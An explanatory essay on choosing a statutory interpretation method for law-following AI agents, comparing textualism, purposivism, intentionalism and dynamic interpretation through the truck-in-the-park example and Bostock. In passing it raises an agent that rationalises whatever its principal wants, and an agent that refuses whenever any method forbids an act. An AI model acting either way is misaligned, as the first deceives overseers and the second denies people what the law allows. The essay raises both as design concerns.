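# Which method of statutory interpretation should an AI agent use?

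## What is the problem of choosing an interpretive method?

Statutory interpretation means working out what a statute, a law enacted by a legislature, requires in a particular case. Judges, lawyers and officials do it, as does anyone who has to fill in a tax return. Usually they don't need a theory to do it. But sometimes the words of a statute support one reading, while its aim or the record of the debates behind it supports another. The reader then needs a general account of which should prevail, called an interpretive method or theory of interpretation. The four that matter most here are textualism, purposivism, intentionalism and dynamic interpretation.

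American judges have never settled on one interpretive method. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who wrote famous law school teaching materials, warned that American courts had no "intelligible, generally accepted, and consistently applied theory" of how to read statutes. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia (1995) quoted the line with regret in *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*. Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, found it still true, even though another justice, Elena Kagan, had said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now".

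### Why an AI agent needs a method

People and software now both read statutes. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on its own on a computer, for example by sending messages, filling in forms and placing orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argued that the law should place duties directly on such agents and, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should require developers to build agents that obey those duties. A law-following AI, as they call it, refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, which law-following agents would refuse to do.

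An agent needs no theory of interpretation to tell that murder is illegal, because it is illegal on any reading of the statute. Interpretation gets harder with the permits, bans and exemptions that an agent meets in ordinary work, where it has to do much of the reading itself. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the agent to consult human lawyers in some situations, but if it did so for every legal question, it would lose much of the efficiency that makes it worth having.

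AI models are becoming more skilled at legal work. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and by the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+s. More skill does not settle which interpretive method an AI should use, though, because skilled judges disagree about method. The Institute for Law & AI held the workshop at the University of Cambridge from 6 to 8 August 2025 for more than forty scholars. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* raises the question of whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist but does not answer it. It notes that somebody will have to make an explicit design decision about interpretation and be comfortable with machines executing it automatically and on a large scale.

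O'Keefe and colleagues give another reason to settle on a method in advance, which is that people need to be able to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law or merely rationalising. If an agent may pick a different method for each task, it will often be able to find one that permits what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants.

### The four methods

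A textualist asks what the words of a statute meant to an ordinary or reasonable reader, usually at the time of enactment. Scalia, the best-known defender of this view, argued mainly that only what the lawgiver has published can fairly bind people. He recalled the story that Nero posted his edicts high up on pillars, where people could hardly read them, and argued that letting the lawgiver's private meaning override the text is similarly tyrannical. He also thought that judges who look for an unexpressed intention will ask what a wise person should have meant and end up with their own opinions.

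Textualism differs from literalism because textualists look for a reasonable reading of the words in context. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that a man who had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Scalia, a textualist, dissented because in ordinary speech to use a gun is to use it as a weapon. The glossary in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), meant for readers without legal training, defines textualism by "plain meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* associates that phrase with an older school, not with today's textualists. A developer who copied the glossary into an agent's instructions might well get an agent that follows the older school.

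A purposivist reads a statute's words so as to serve the aim for which the legislature passed it. In Hart and Sacks's classic instructions, the interpreter works out what purpose one ought to attribute to the statute, assuming a legislature of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", and then reads the words to carry out that purpose. The main reason for this approach is that legislators write in general terms, which also cover cases unrelated to the problem they were trying to solve.

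The standard example is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1892. A New York church had hired an English rector, and a federal statute banned bringing in a foreigner under a contract for "labor or service of any kind". The Court conceded that the words covered the rector but ruled for the church because, it said, Congress had been aiming at manual labour. Scalia thought this was judicial lawmaking, and he had a good textual argument. The statute contained express exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which make no sense if it reached only manual workers.

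Textualists and purposivists both read words in context, but they differ over which context comes first. According to the legal scholar John Manning, whom Fallon quotes, textualists give priority to evidence of how a reasonable person would have used the words, while purposivists give priority to evidence of how a reasonable person who knew the circumstances of enactment would have addressed the problem that prompted the statute.

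An intentionalist asks what the enacting legislature meant or would have decided, and may look for the answer in committee reports, debates and drafts, which lawyers call legislative history. The usual argument for this method is that the people chose their representatives, so courts should carry out what those representatives intended. An obvious objection is that a legislature has no mind. Richard Ekins, the leading recent defender of legislative intent, answers that its members share a standing intention to change the law when there is good reason to, and that when they enact a bill, the legislature as a body intends what the bill contains. Critics reply that many members never read the provision in dispute, and that legislators often compromise by agreeing on wording because they cannot agree on what it should achieve. Fallon reports that both textualists and purposivists now widely accept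 this criticism, at least for American legislatures.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, says that the purpose a reasonable person might see a law as serving is very different from the intentions, or mental states, of the people who drafted or enacted it. Purpose and intention sound like the same thing, and the *Holy Trinity* court treated them that way.

A dynamic interpreter lets the meaning of a statute develop with later law, facts and values. William Eskridge argued in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1994) that a judge may consider what a statute ought to mean given society's present needs and goals. The main reason is that statutes become obsolete. Legislatures find it hard to revise them, as Guido Calabresi argued in 1982, so people go on living under laws that no legislature would enact today. Scalia quoted both men and rejected their view because he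 thought it incompatible with democracy for unelected judges to decide what laws ought to mean.

### The truck in the park

An example from a 1958 debate can be used to compare the methods. The debate was between the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart (not the Hart who co-wrote the purposivist materials) and Lon Fuller, a critic of his theory of law. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He argued that general words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is open to argument whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

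Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens, who think it an eyesore, invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the rule's core or its penumbra. As Schauer points out, the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so the difficulty does not come from a vague word. Fuller claimed that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in seemingly easy cases, without some grasp of what the rule is for.

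Fuller thought that purpose can also tighten a rule. In his second example, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would have been unfaithful to the law. By the same reasoning, a purposivist AI agent will sometimes refuse what the words of a statute alone would permit.

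In the version used from here on, a town council passed an ordinance in 1950 with the words "no vehicles in the park". Today a veterans' association asks an AI agent to plan a ceremony and book a working army truck to stand in the park as a war memorial. Fuller left the rest of the evidence open. We will assume the following evidence so that the methods give different answers.

| Method | Evidence about the ordinance | May the agent book the truck? |
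|---|---|---|
| Textualism | An ordinary reader, in 1950 or now, would call a working army truck a vehicle | No |
| Purposivism | The purpose of the ban is quiet and safety, and a parked memorial threatens neither | Yes |
| Intentionalism | The council's minutes show that the members meant to exclude military displays | No |
| Dynamic interpretation | Later heritage law favours memorials | Yes |

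The methods split two against two, so a majority cannot settle the question. The two that refuse do so for different reasons. A textualist would not consult the minutes, while an intentionalist would change sides if the minutes were different, even if the text stayed the same. The example is also a relatively easy case for intentionalism. Doubts about collective intention are strongest for a large legislature with two chambers and competing parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that small, cohesive groups can plausibly have genuine intentions, and a town council is much closer to such a group than Congress is.

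### Three kinds of doubt

Suppose the agent reports that it is 60 per cent confident that the booking is lawful. That figure could describe three quite different situations.

The agent may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the site for the truck lies inside the park boundary or whether the council has since repealed the ordinance. It can resolve this kind of doubt with a search or a phone call.

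Or it may know the facts but be unsure what a method implies. According to Schauer, Fuller did not think the truck was clearly a vehicle in the context of this rule, and two textualists could disagree about a truck on a pedestal. Intentionalists must similarly decide which intention counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a legislature that intends to quarantine everyone with a contagious disease and also intends the quarantine to cover psoriasis, which is not contagious. The intended rule then conflicts with the intended application. The council's intentions could conflict in a similar way. If its members wanted quiet and safety and also wanted no military displays, a stationary truck would be consistent with the first wish but not the second. The table avoids this doubt because its entries are stipulated. In real cases, legal research and careful argument can reduce the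 doubt, but perhaps not eliminate it.

The last kind of doubt is about which method is right. Even when every fact in the table is fixed and every method yields a definite verdict, this doubt can leave the agent not knowing whether to book the truck. Philosophers call it normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain if all the facts were known. The label fits because people mostly defend the methods by appeal to values such as democracy, fairness and the rule of law. Textualists and intentionalists both appeal to democracy but draw opposite conclusions from it, and the agent could not settle that disagreement by searching the council's archive further.

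The question of which method is correct may have no right answer. On H.L.A. Hart's theory of law, the shared practice of judges and other officials ultimately determines how statutes contribute to the law. If judges share no method, and nothing else they agree on singles one out, it is indeterminate which method is correct. Ronald Dworkin held instead that the law consists of the principles that best fit and justify a community's legal practices. On that view, a method could be correct even if judges don't agree on it. Under either theory, the agent must still decide whether to book the truck.

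### How an agent differs from a judge

Much of the writing on method is advice to judges, and some of it does not apply to AI agents. A judge rules after the event, on a dispute that two parties have argued, whereas an agent acts before any ruling. No court has considered the truck, and perhaps none ever will, and the citizens who think it an eyesore have not argued their case.

A judge's reading also makes law for other people, because courts follow earlier decisions. Much of Scalia's argument depends on that power and the risk that judges will abuse it. An agent's reading binds nobody. If the agent decides that the truck is lawful, the council can still object and a court can still disagree. The complaint about unelected lawmakers therefore has less force against an agent. The argument from fair notice has at least as much force, because an agent, like a citizen, is outside the legislature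 and works from the published text. However, a developer's choice of method may apply to every copy of an agent at once, so a reading without legal authority could become the working rule for many people.

A judge has to resolve the case, but an agent can decline to decide. It can tell the association that it will not book the truck, put the question to the town clerk or a lawyer, or suggest that the association ask the council for permission. Refusing does not break the ordinance, but if the purposivist or the dynamic interpreter is right, it denies the veterans something that the law allows. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their proposal would be much less attractive if obeying the law unavoidably made an agent much less useful. An agent that refused whenever any method forbade an act could easily have this problem.

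They leave open whether an agent should rely on its own judgement of the law or on a prediction of what a court would decide. For the choice of method, this question has three candidate answers. The agent can commit to one method, reading every statute by it and accepting the results. It can track the court with power over the question, adopting the method, or simply the answer, that the court would choose. Or it can weigh the methods, giving each a degree of belief, scoring booking and not booking the truck under each, and taking the option with the best weighted total.

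## How often do the methods give different answers?

The truck memorial is an artificial case, with the evidence arranged so that the methods give different answers. Most questions about the same ordinance are simpler. Suppose a member of the veterans' association wants to drive a car across the grass to deliver folding chairs. The ordinance's text and purpose both forbid it, the council of 1950 almost certainly meant to forbid it, and heritage law doesn't apply. An agent that met only questions like this could use any of the four methods and get the same answers.

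### Why high courts overstate disagreement

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter thinks lawyers agree on the answers to nearly all legal questions. His *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009) describes "massive and pervasive agreement about the law" and pictures legal questions as a pyramid. The base contains every dispute that somebody brings to a lawyer, and the tip contains the judgments of the highest court. He guessed that the base is something like a million times as large as the tip. Most disputes end on the way up, because lawyers tell most prospective clients that they have no claim, most lawsuits settle by the time the two sides have exchanged evidence, and most losers at trial do not appeal. Leiter thinks this happens because almost everyone involved can already see what the law requires, so often they have only the size of the settlement left to argue about.

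American court statistics roughly fit this pattern. Leiter cites figures for 2007, when federal trial courts closed 254,850 cases and litigants filed 60,668 appeals. The Supreme Court hears very few of those. In *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, Krishnakumar (2026) studied 667 of the Court's statutory cases from January 2006 to June 2022. That is about 40 a year, or one for every 6,000 or so cases that the trial courts closed in 2007.

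Those 40 are nothing like a random sample. People have most reason to appeal when the law is unclear, so unclear cases are concentrated in the highest courts, which Leiter calls a selection effect. Most writing on interpretive method is about supreme courts, so its readers will think statutes are far more contested than they are.

An AI agent usually deals with questions that no one would take to a lawyer, such as whether a form needs a second signature or whether a shop may email its old customers. Hard questions may still make up a larger share of its work than this suggests, because some principals will push for whichever reading suits them, and because the agent will have to apply old statutes to things their drafters had never heard of.

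Leiter's pyramid is also weaker evidence of agreement than he thinks, because people drop good claims when lawsuits are too expensive. He grants that strategy plays some part and can work in either direction, since a company may litigate at long odds and a convicted defendant will often appeal even when the law is clear. The article *Explaining legal agreement* likewise argues that agreement is pervasive in the United States and probably in many other countries. These arguments make it reasonable to believe that disagreement about method seldom matters, but they don't show how often it does.

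### Agreement on answers without agreement on method

Lawyers who disagree about method might still agree on answers, because the methods usually give the same answer. Leiter considers this possibility using *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him property in his will. The dissent argued that the will was valid under the statute on wills, so Palmer should inherit. The majority held that the legislature would never have wanted a murderer to profit from his crime. Two judges could disagree in this way and never notice it if none of their cases involved an heir who had murdered the testator.

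Leiter doubts that such hidden disagreement is common. He thinks judges and lawyers are opportunists who use whichever method suits the case in front of them.

If the methods give the same answers to questions that lawyers find easy, an agent can adopt any of them and will seldom go wrong. But if lawyers agree because they share precedents, habits and a loose mixture of tools, an agent that strictly applied a single method could answer even an easy question in a way that hardly any lawyer would accept.

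The best evidence on how judges outside the Supreme Court interpret statutes comes from a survey by the law professor Abbe Gluck and the former judge Richard Posner, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2018. They interviewed 42 judges of the federal courts of appeals, which decide far more statutory cases than the Supreme Court does. Popkin (2018), in *2018 Supplement to Statutory Interpretation*, collects their main findings. Most of the judges resisted being asked what their theory of interpretation was. Many had never thought about how they developed their approach, and one said, "I'm just a common law judge". Gluck and Posner called the pattern "intentional eclecticism".

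None of the 42 judges would accept the label "textualist" without qualification, and those who cared most about text chose hybrids such as "textualist-pragmatist". All of the judges used legislative history, and only 17 advocated using dictionaries. According to the passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?*, none was a thoroughgoing purposivist either. None ranked purpose above text, only one claimed to start from purpose, and even those who valued purpose most would not use it to go beyond a statute's words. Gluck and Posner saw no significant difference between judges appointed by presidents of different parties. Age mattered more, with younger judges relying more on rules and canons.

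The sample of forty-two judges is small, and The Volokh Conspiracy passes on a doubt about whether they were typical. Some may also have shaped their answers to please Posner, whose dislike of formal theories of interpretation was well known. The judges' published opinions are more formal than their interview answers because, they explained, the public expects formal reasoning. Some described the canons as "window dressing" for results they had reached in other ways. An AI model that learned interpretation from published opinions would therefore learn how judges justify their decisions, which may not be how they make them.

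### What the justices cite

Krishnakumar recorded which tools the justices cited in the 1,358 opinions, including concurrences and dissents, that they wrote in her 667 cases. The table shows six of the justices. She lists the first four, but not Kagan or Breyer, among those whom commentators widely consider textualists or close to it. "Consequences" means arguments about the practical results of a reading. For example, in a 2021 case about a computer-crime statute, Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the government's reading would make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer.

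| Justice (number of opinions) | Text or plain meaning | Purpose | Legislative history | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia (127) | 48.8% | 10.2% | 2.4% | 28.3% |
| Thomas (202) | 46.5% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 21.8% |
| Gorsuch (49) | 44.9% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 44.9% |
| Alito (151) | 41.1% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 45.0% |
| Kagan (76) | 47.4% | 42.1% | 26.3% | 38.2% |
| Breyer (159) | 22.0% | 40.3% | 39.6% | 49.7% |

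The figures for text look low partly because Krishnakumar counted dictionaries, grammar and comparisons with the rest of the statute separately. Kagan, who said that "we're all textualists now", cited text about as often as Scalia but cited purpose four times as often. So the justices' labels do help predict how often they cite purpose, but they are much less useful for predicting how often they cite consequences, which textualist theory rejects as a guide to meaning. Gorsuch and Alito cited consequences more often than Kagan, and only about 15 per cent of the opinions that used such arguments did so to answer an opposing opinion.

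The justices cited the Court's own precedents more often than they used any of these tools, in 58.9 per cent of opinions. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons*, a study of 296 earlier cases from the same Court, had already suggested that the justices rely heavily on precedent when a text is unclear. When a court has already ruled on the point, an agent can often follow the ruling without its own theory of interpretation. But citing a precedent can hide the method behind it. SCOTUSblog gives the example of an opinion on burglary in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited no legislative history but quoted an older case on what Congress had wanted. That case had drawn its account from hearings and committee reports.

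Krishnakumar warns that her counts describe how justices justify their decisions in public, not why they reached them. Different citations also need not lead to different results. The Congressional Research Service (2018) says that textualists and purposivists may both use any of the usual tools, but that judges' theories may affect the order in which they use the tools and how much weight they give each one. Nelson (2005), in *What is Textualism?*, argued that textualists and intentionalists reach systematically different results even without useful legislative history, but that the differences are less clear-cut than either side claims.

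### When text and purpose pull apart

The weighting mattered a great deal in *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states set up no exchange, so the federal government ran one for them, and the Court had to decide whether people who bought insurance there could have the credits. Taken alone, the quoted phrase seems to exclude those buyers.

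The Supreme Court said yes by six votes to three. According to Selby, in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains*, Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion gave great weight to the argument that judges should not wreck one of the Act's main aims by insisting on a literal reading that Congress probably never intended. The three dissenters thought the language was too clear for that. Roberts turned to the Act's purpose only after reading the phrase alongside the rest of the Act and finding it ambiguous, and he did not present himself as overriding the text.

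Five of the nine justices who sat in *King* are on Krishnakumar's list of textualists and near-textualists, including Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, who joined him, so anyone who predicted the result by counting textualists would have been wrong.

### Method or politics?

It is much harder to find out how often the method, rather than the judge's politics, decides a case. The closest thing to a test is *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?* (Brudney and Baum, 2026), which covers more than 660 Supreme Court decisions on labour and employment law from 1969 to 2024. Krishnakumar, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, reports that the share of majority opinions referring to dictionaries rose from 1.0 per cent in the 1969 to 1976 terms to 30.6 per cent in the 2014 to 2023 terms. Over the same period, the share referring to purpose fell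 from 84.5 to 45.8 per cent, and the share referring to legislative history fell from 48.5 to 13.9 per cent.

Brudney and Baum found that relying on ordinary meaning had "virtually no constraining effect" on justices, in the sense of leading them to results they disliked. Under the last two chief justices, both conservatives and liberals reached the results one would expect from their politics more often when they relied on ordinary meaning than when they didn't. The clearest sign of constraint came from the use of legislative history in the 1970s and early 1980s, when conservative justices were substantially more likely to reach a liberal result if they cited it.

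Method may still matter in some cases. Brudney and Baum studied one field of law, in the court where the selection effect is strongest, and justices choose their tools case by case, perhaps after they have made up their minds. A proper test would give the same judges the same cases twice, with instructions to use a different method each time, and count how many answers changed, though Supreme Court justices are unlikely to take part. The study does undermine the assumption that a judge who announces a method gives up much freedom by doing so.

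### How ordinary readers choose

Experimenters can at least create cases where a rule's text and purpose conflict, and see which one people follow. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, asked people at 15 sites around the world which acts violated a rule in such cases. People mostly followed the text, but how strongly they did so varied considerably between sites, because people's moral view of the act influenced their judgment more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral view aside altogether.

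The researchers then tried a game in which two players had an incentive to give the same answer but could not communicate. This made people follow the literal meaning even more closely. Hannikainen and colleagues, whose studies had 5,794 participants in all, explain that people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still expect each other to notice its wording. The town council and the veterans are in a similar position to the players if they don't communicate.

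The researchers designed the conflicts themselves, so the experiments cannot measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary life. They do suggest that when a conflict arises, readers tend to favor the same side, though not unanimously. Researchers have since tested AI models on similar conflicts.

### A small share of a very large number

No one has a good figure for how often the methods diverge on everyday questions, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the methods give different answers to 1 legal question in 1,000, and all the copies of a widely used agent together face a million legal questions a day, the choice of method changes 1,000 answers a day. Krishnakumar found fewer statutory cases than that in sixteen and a half terms of the Supreme Court, and far from all of those depended on method. The figure would be 10 a day if the rate were 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 a day if it were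 1 in 100.

If there were 10 such questions a day, the developer could send them all to a lawyer and wouldn't need a theory of interpretation. At 1,000 a day, with an hour for each, it would need about 125 lawyers working eight-hour days. That would be expensive, but perhaps not unreasonable for a large company. In either case the agent would first have to recognise the questions on which the methods give different answers, which it couldn't do if it only ever applied one method.

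Many of the thousand would also be repeats. If a few hundred towns have copied the same park ordinance, the agent may have to answer the truck question repeatedly. A lawyer may need to review the wording only once, but without that review, an agent that has chosen badly will give the same wrong answer in all of those towns.

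## Does choosing one method settle the answer? The case of Bostock

Suppose a developer writes "use textualism" into the agent's instructions. That settles the truck question, but only because the example stipulated what an ordinary reader would say. Judges have to work that out for themselves. In Bostock, decided in 2020, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court looked for the ordinary meaning of a short phrase in an employment statute at the time Congress passed it, and they split six to three.

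### Three dismissals

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court decided three cases together. Gerald Bostock had worked for Clayton County as a child welfare advocate for a decade when he joined a gay softball league. The county soon fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. Altitude Express, a skydiving company in New York, fired the instructor Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. A Michigan funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when hired, after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman.

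All three sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to fire or otherwise "discriminate against any individual" because of "such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The list does not include sexual orientation or gender identity. In the Supreme Court, the employers did not dispute that they had fired the three for being gay or transgender, so the justices only had to decide whether that was discrimination because of sex.

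Justice Neil Gorsuch held that it was, in an opinion that Roberts and the Court's four liberals joined. Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas, and Brett Kavanaugh wrote a separate dissent. As *Textualism, Dynamism, and the Meaning of Sex* points out, Gorsuch, Alito, and Kavanaugh all assumed that courts should enforce the ordinary meaning a statute had when it was enacted.

### Gorsuch's two employees

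Gorsuch assumed, in the employers' favour, that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female. He read "because of" as the law's traditional but-for test, under which something is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. An event can have several such causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both may have caused the crash.

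Gorsuch then read "discriminate against" to mean treating a person worse than others in a similar situation. He read "individual" to mean a particular person and not a class, so treating men and women equally badly as groups is no defence. He therefore concluded that an employer breaks the law if it intentionally fires someone it would have kept had that person's sex been different.

He then imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical in the employer's eyes. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal. Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to an employer that fires a transgender woman but would keep an otherwise identical colleague who had been female at birth.

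The employers objected that this comparison changes both Bostock's sex and his sexual orientation, since a woman attracted to men is straight. They wanted to keep sexual orientation the same and compare him with a lesbian, whom the county would also have fired. The table shows what happens under a policy of firing gay employees.

| Employee | Attracted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Fired |
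| Woman | Men | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Fired |
| Man | Women | Kept |

Sex makes the difference if one compares the gay man with the straight woman, but not if one compares him with the lesbian. The instruction to change one thing at a time does not settle which comparison to make, because "attracted to men" and "attracted to the same sex" both accurately describe Bostock.

Gorsuch replied with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. This employer could say that he rejects female mechanics and male secretaries for the same reason, which is that they defy the gender roles of the 1950s. Described this way, his policy seems to treat men and women alike, yet nobody doubts that it discriminates by sex. This is a good reply, because an employer could redescribe many sex-based rules in the same way. But it depends on a view about which comparisons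 are fair. Gorsuch could not have found that view in a dictionary, and he supported it with earlier rulings. In one of them, from 1971, the Court had ruled against a company that refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers.

### The two dissents

Alito asked what the words had conveyed to reasonable people in 1964. He wrote that if someone had surveyed every American that year, hardly any would have thought that discrimination because of sex included discrimination because of sexual orientation, let alone gender identity. He added that until 2017 no federal appeals court had read Title VII as Gorsuch did, and that members of Congress had spent 45 years introducing bills to add sexual orientation to the statute's list of protected traits.

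Alito also attacked the causal argument. An employer could ask applicants to state on a form whether they were gay, as the US military did at the time, and reject those who said yes without learning whether they were men or women. Alito thought that nobody can intentionally discriminate because of a trait they don't know about. Gorsuch answered with a form that has a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law without learning any applicant's race or religion. Alito replied that race and religion are both on the statute's list, whereas an employer learns nothing about an applicant's sex from a tick in the "gay" box. According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*, he also objected that Gorsuch's two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex.

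Alito compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag. In his view, Gorsuch had updated an old statute to suit current values, as a dynamic interpreter would.

Kavanaugh distinguished literal meaning from ordinary meaning. One of his examples was a ban on vehicles in the park, which would literally cover a baby stroller, although no good judge would read it that way. Similarly, a "cold war" could literally be any war fought in winter, but nobody uses the phrase like that. He thought Gorsuch had defined the parts of a phrase and added them up, and so had missed what people mean by the whole. OnLabor quotes him as writing that "Bostock and Zarda were fired because they were gay, not because they were men".

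### Where the opinions part

Gorsuch agreed that a phrase can ordinarily mean something different from its words taken literally, although Kavanaugh's complaint suggests that he read word by word on principle. He cited a 1931 case in which the Court held that "vehicle", in a law on stolen vehicles, did not cover aeroplanes, even though the word could literally include them. He also conceded that if a friend asked the three employees why they had lost their jobs, they would probably say it was for being gay or transgender. But he said this was because people tend to name only the main cause in conversation. The justices largely agreed about how people talk, but disagreed about whether this determines the meaning of "because of" in a statute.

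They also disagreed about how much the expectations of people in 1964 matter. Gorsuch thought they did not matter, because a broadly worded rule will apply to cases that nobody had in mind. For example, in 1998 the Court had held that Title VII covers the harassment of men by other men, which was not what worried Congress in 1964. Soon after the Act passed, even the agency that enforces it thought employers could list men's jobs and women's jobs separately. Gorsuch also asked how many people would have to foresee an application, and how soon, if expectations did count.

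Alito could fairly answer that he was asking how people understood the words, not what they predicted. In 1950 hardly anyone would have expected a ban on vehicles in the park to cover electric scooters, but many would have agreed that it did if shown one. But gay employees were not new in 1964, and Alito believed that readers at the time would have denied that firing them was sex discrimination. Such a denial is better evidence about meaning than a failure to foresee an application, but it isn't conclusive, because prejudice could produce the same denial. Gorsuch warned that applying a law to a group often looks unexpected because the group is unpopular.

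Finally, the opinions differ in how much they consider beyond the text. Grove (2020), in *Which Textualism?*, calls Gorsuch's approach formalistic textualism. Interpreters who use it parse the text closely, focus on its semantic context (roughly, how the surrounding words affect a phrase's meaning) and play down other concerns. The dissenters practised what she calls flexible textualism, which also uses social context and practical consequences to make sense of the text. Grove prefers formalistic textualism because she thinks it better protects the legitimacy of the courts.

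Her labels fit these opinions better than the justices' overall records. Gorsuch dismissed the employers' warnings about bathrooms and dress codes as "naked policy appeals", but Krishnakumar's counts show that he often cites consequences himself. An agent that learned textualism by imitating Gorsuch might therefore learn either version.

### Did one side simply get textualism wrong?

If one side had misapplied the method, "use textualism" could still be a clear instruction that some justices failed to follow. Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021) argue in *Bostock was Bogus* that the majority did misapply it. They say that in ordinary language discrimination because of sex does not include discrimination because of sexual orientation, and that Gorsuch's but-for argument breaks basic rules of counterfactual reasoning. They conclude that if textualism is right, *Bostock* was wrongly decided. They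 do not condemn the decision, because they reject textualism and think American judges are pluralists who combine several kinds of argument.

The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman defended Gorsuch in *Bostock and Textualism*. He argued that on Berman and Krishnamurthi's logic, a woman could be imprisoned for doing something that only men are allowed to do, and the state would still not be punishing her because of her sex. In a shorter blog post, also titled *Bostock and textualism* (2023), he added that discriminating against both gay men and lesbians does not cancel out the discrimination. If it did, employers could use similar pairings to escape the statute.

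The prison example is persuasive about causation, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reader in 1964 would have seen the matter that way. *Dimensional Disparate Treatment* tries to fill that gap by defending *Bostock* on textualist terms. Its defence depends on an ordinary reader who takes account of how legislatures typically communicate, and who is therefore more sophisticated than the person whose common parlance Kavanaugh relies on. *Text Is Not Enough* rejects the picture of duelling textualists and argues that the opinions show judges drawing on many kinds of legal argument, as they always have.

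Each of these camps includes capable lawyers who know the theory well, and an AI model's training data will include arguments from all of them. One camp may be right, but a developer who believes that textualism, properly understood, gives only one answer here would still need to tell the agent which understanding is correct.

### What ordinary readers say

Alito imagined a survey taken in 1964, and researchers have recently conducted real surveys. As *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes, they ask ordinary people legal questions and compare the answers with the conclusions of textualist judges.

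In *Finding Original Public Meaning*, Macleod ran survey experiments on Title VII with nationally representative samples. Participants applied phrases such as "because of" to cases of dismissal in context, and the results strongly favoured the employees. Macleod concludes that the statute's original public meaning prohibits discrimination against gay and transgender workers, contrary to what Alito and Kavanaugh assumed about ordinary readers.

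Kavanaugh may still be right about everyday speech. People can say that a man lost his job because he was gay and also agree, when asked in the statute's words, that he lost it because of his sex. Which answer counts as the ordinary meaning depends on which question textualists should ask. Another problem is that Macleod's respondents were not reading in 1964. The meaning of "because of" has probably changed little since then, but attitudes to gay people have changed a great deal, and Hannikainen and colleagues found that moral views can influence how people apply a rule.

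Tobia and Mikhail (2021), in *Two Types of Empirical Textualism*, explain why surveys are unlikely to end the dispute. They attribute to Alito and Kavanaugh the view that ordinary meaning is simply how ordinary people understand the statute's language. They attribute to Gorsuch the view that it combines the common understanding of the terms with the legal meanings courts have already given them and whatever follows logically from those. They illustrate the difference with their own experiment on public judgments about discrimination "because of" sex. Someone who shares Gorsuch's view can accept the results of an unfavourable survey and say that the respondents did not know the but-for test.

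According to Tobia and Mikhail, the dissenters' view in Bostock was the one that survey results could most easily refute, and Macleod's results went against it.

### What later rulings did with the reasoning

The justices disagreed over comparisons again in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors. The challenge rested on the Constitution, and Roberts, writing for the majority, left open whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII, but said it would not have helped the challengers anyway. He argued that a transgender boy who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria still could not get it under the Tennessee law if his sex at birth had been male, because he would not have a diagnosis for which the law allows it. Sotomayor, in dissent, objected that a doctor could prescribe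 the drugs to help a male child, but not a female child, look more like a boy. As in *Bostock*, the two sides disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing the person's sex. Roberts held the diagnosis fixed, while Sotomayor held the desired effect fixed.

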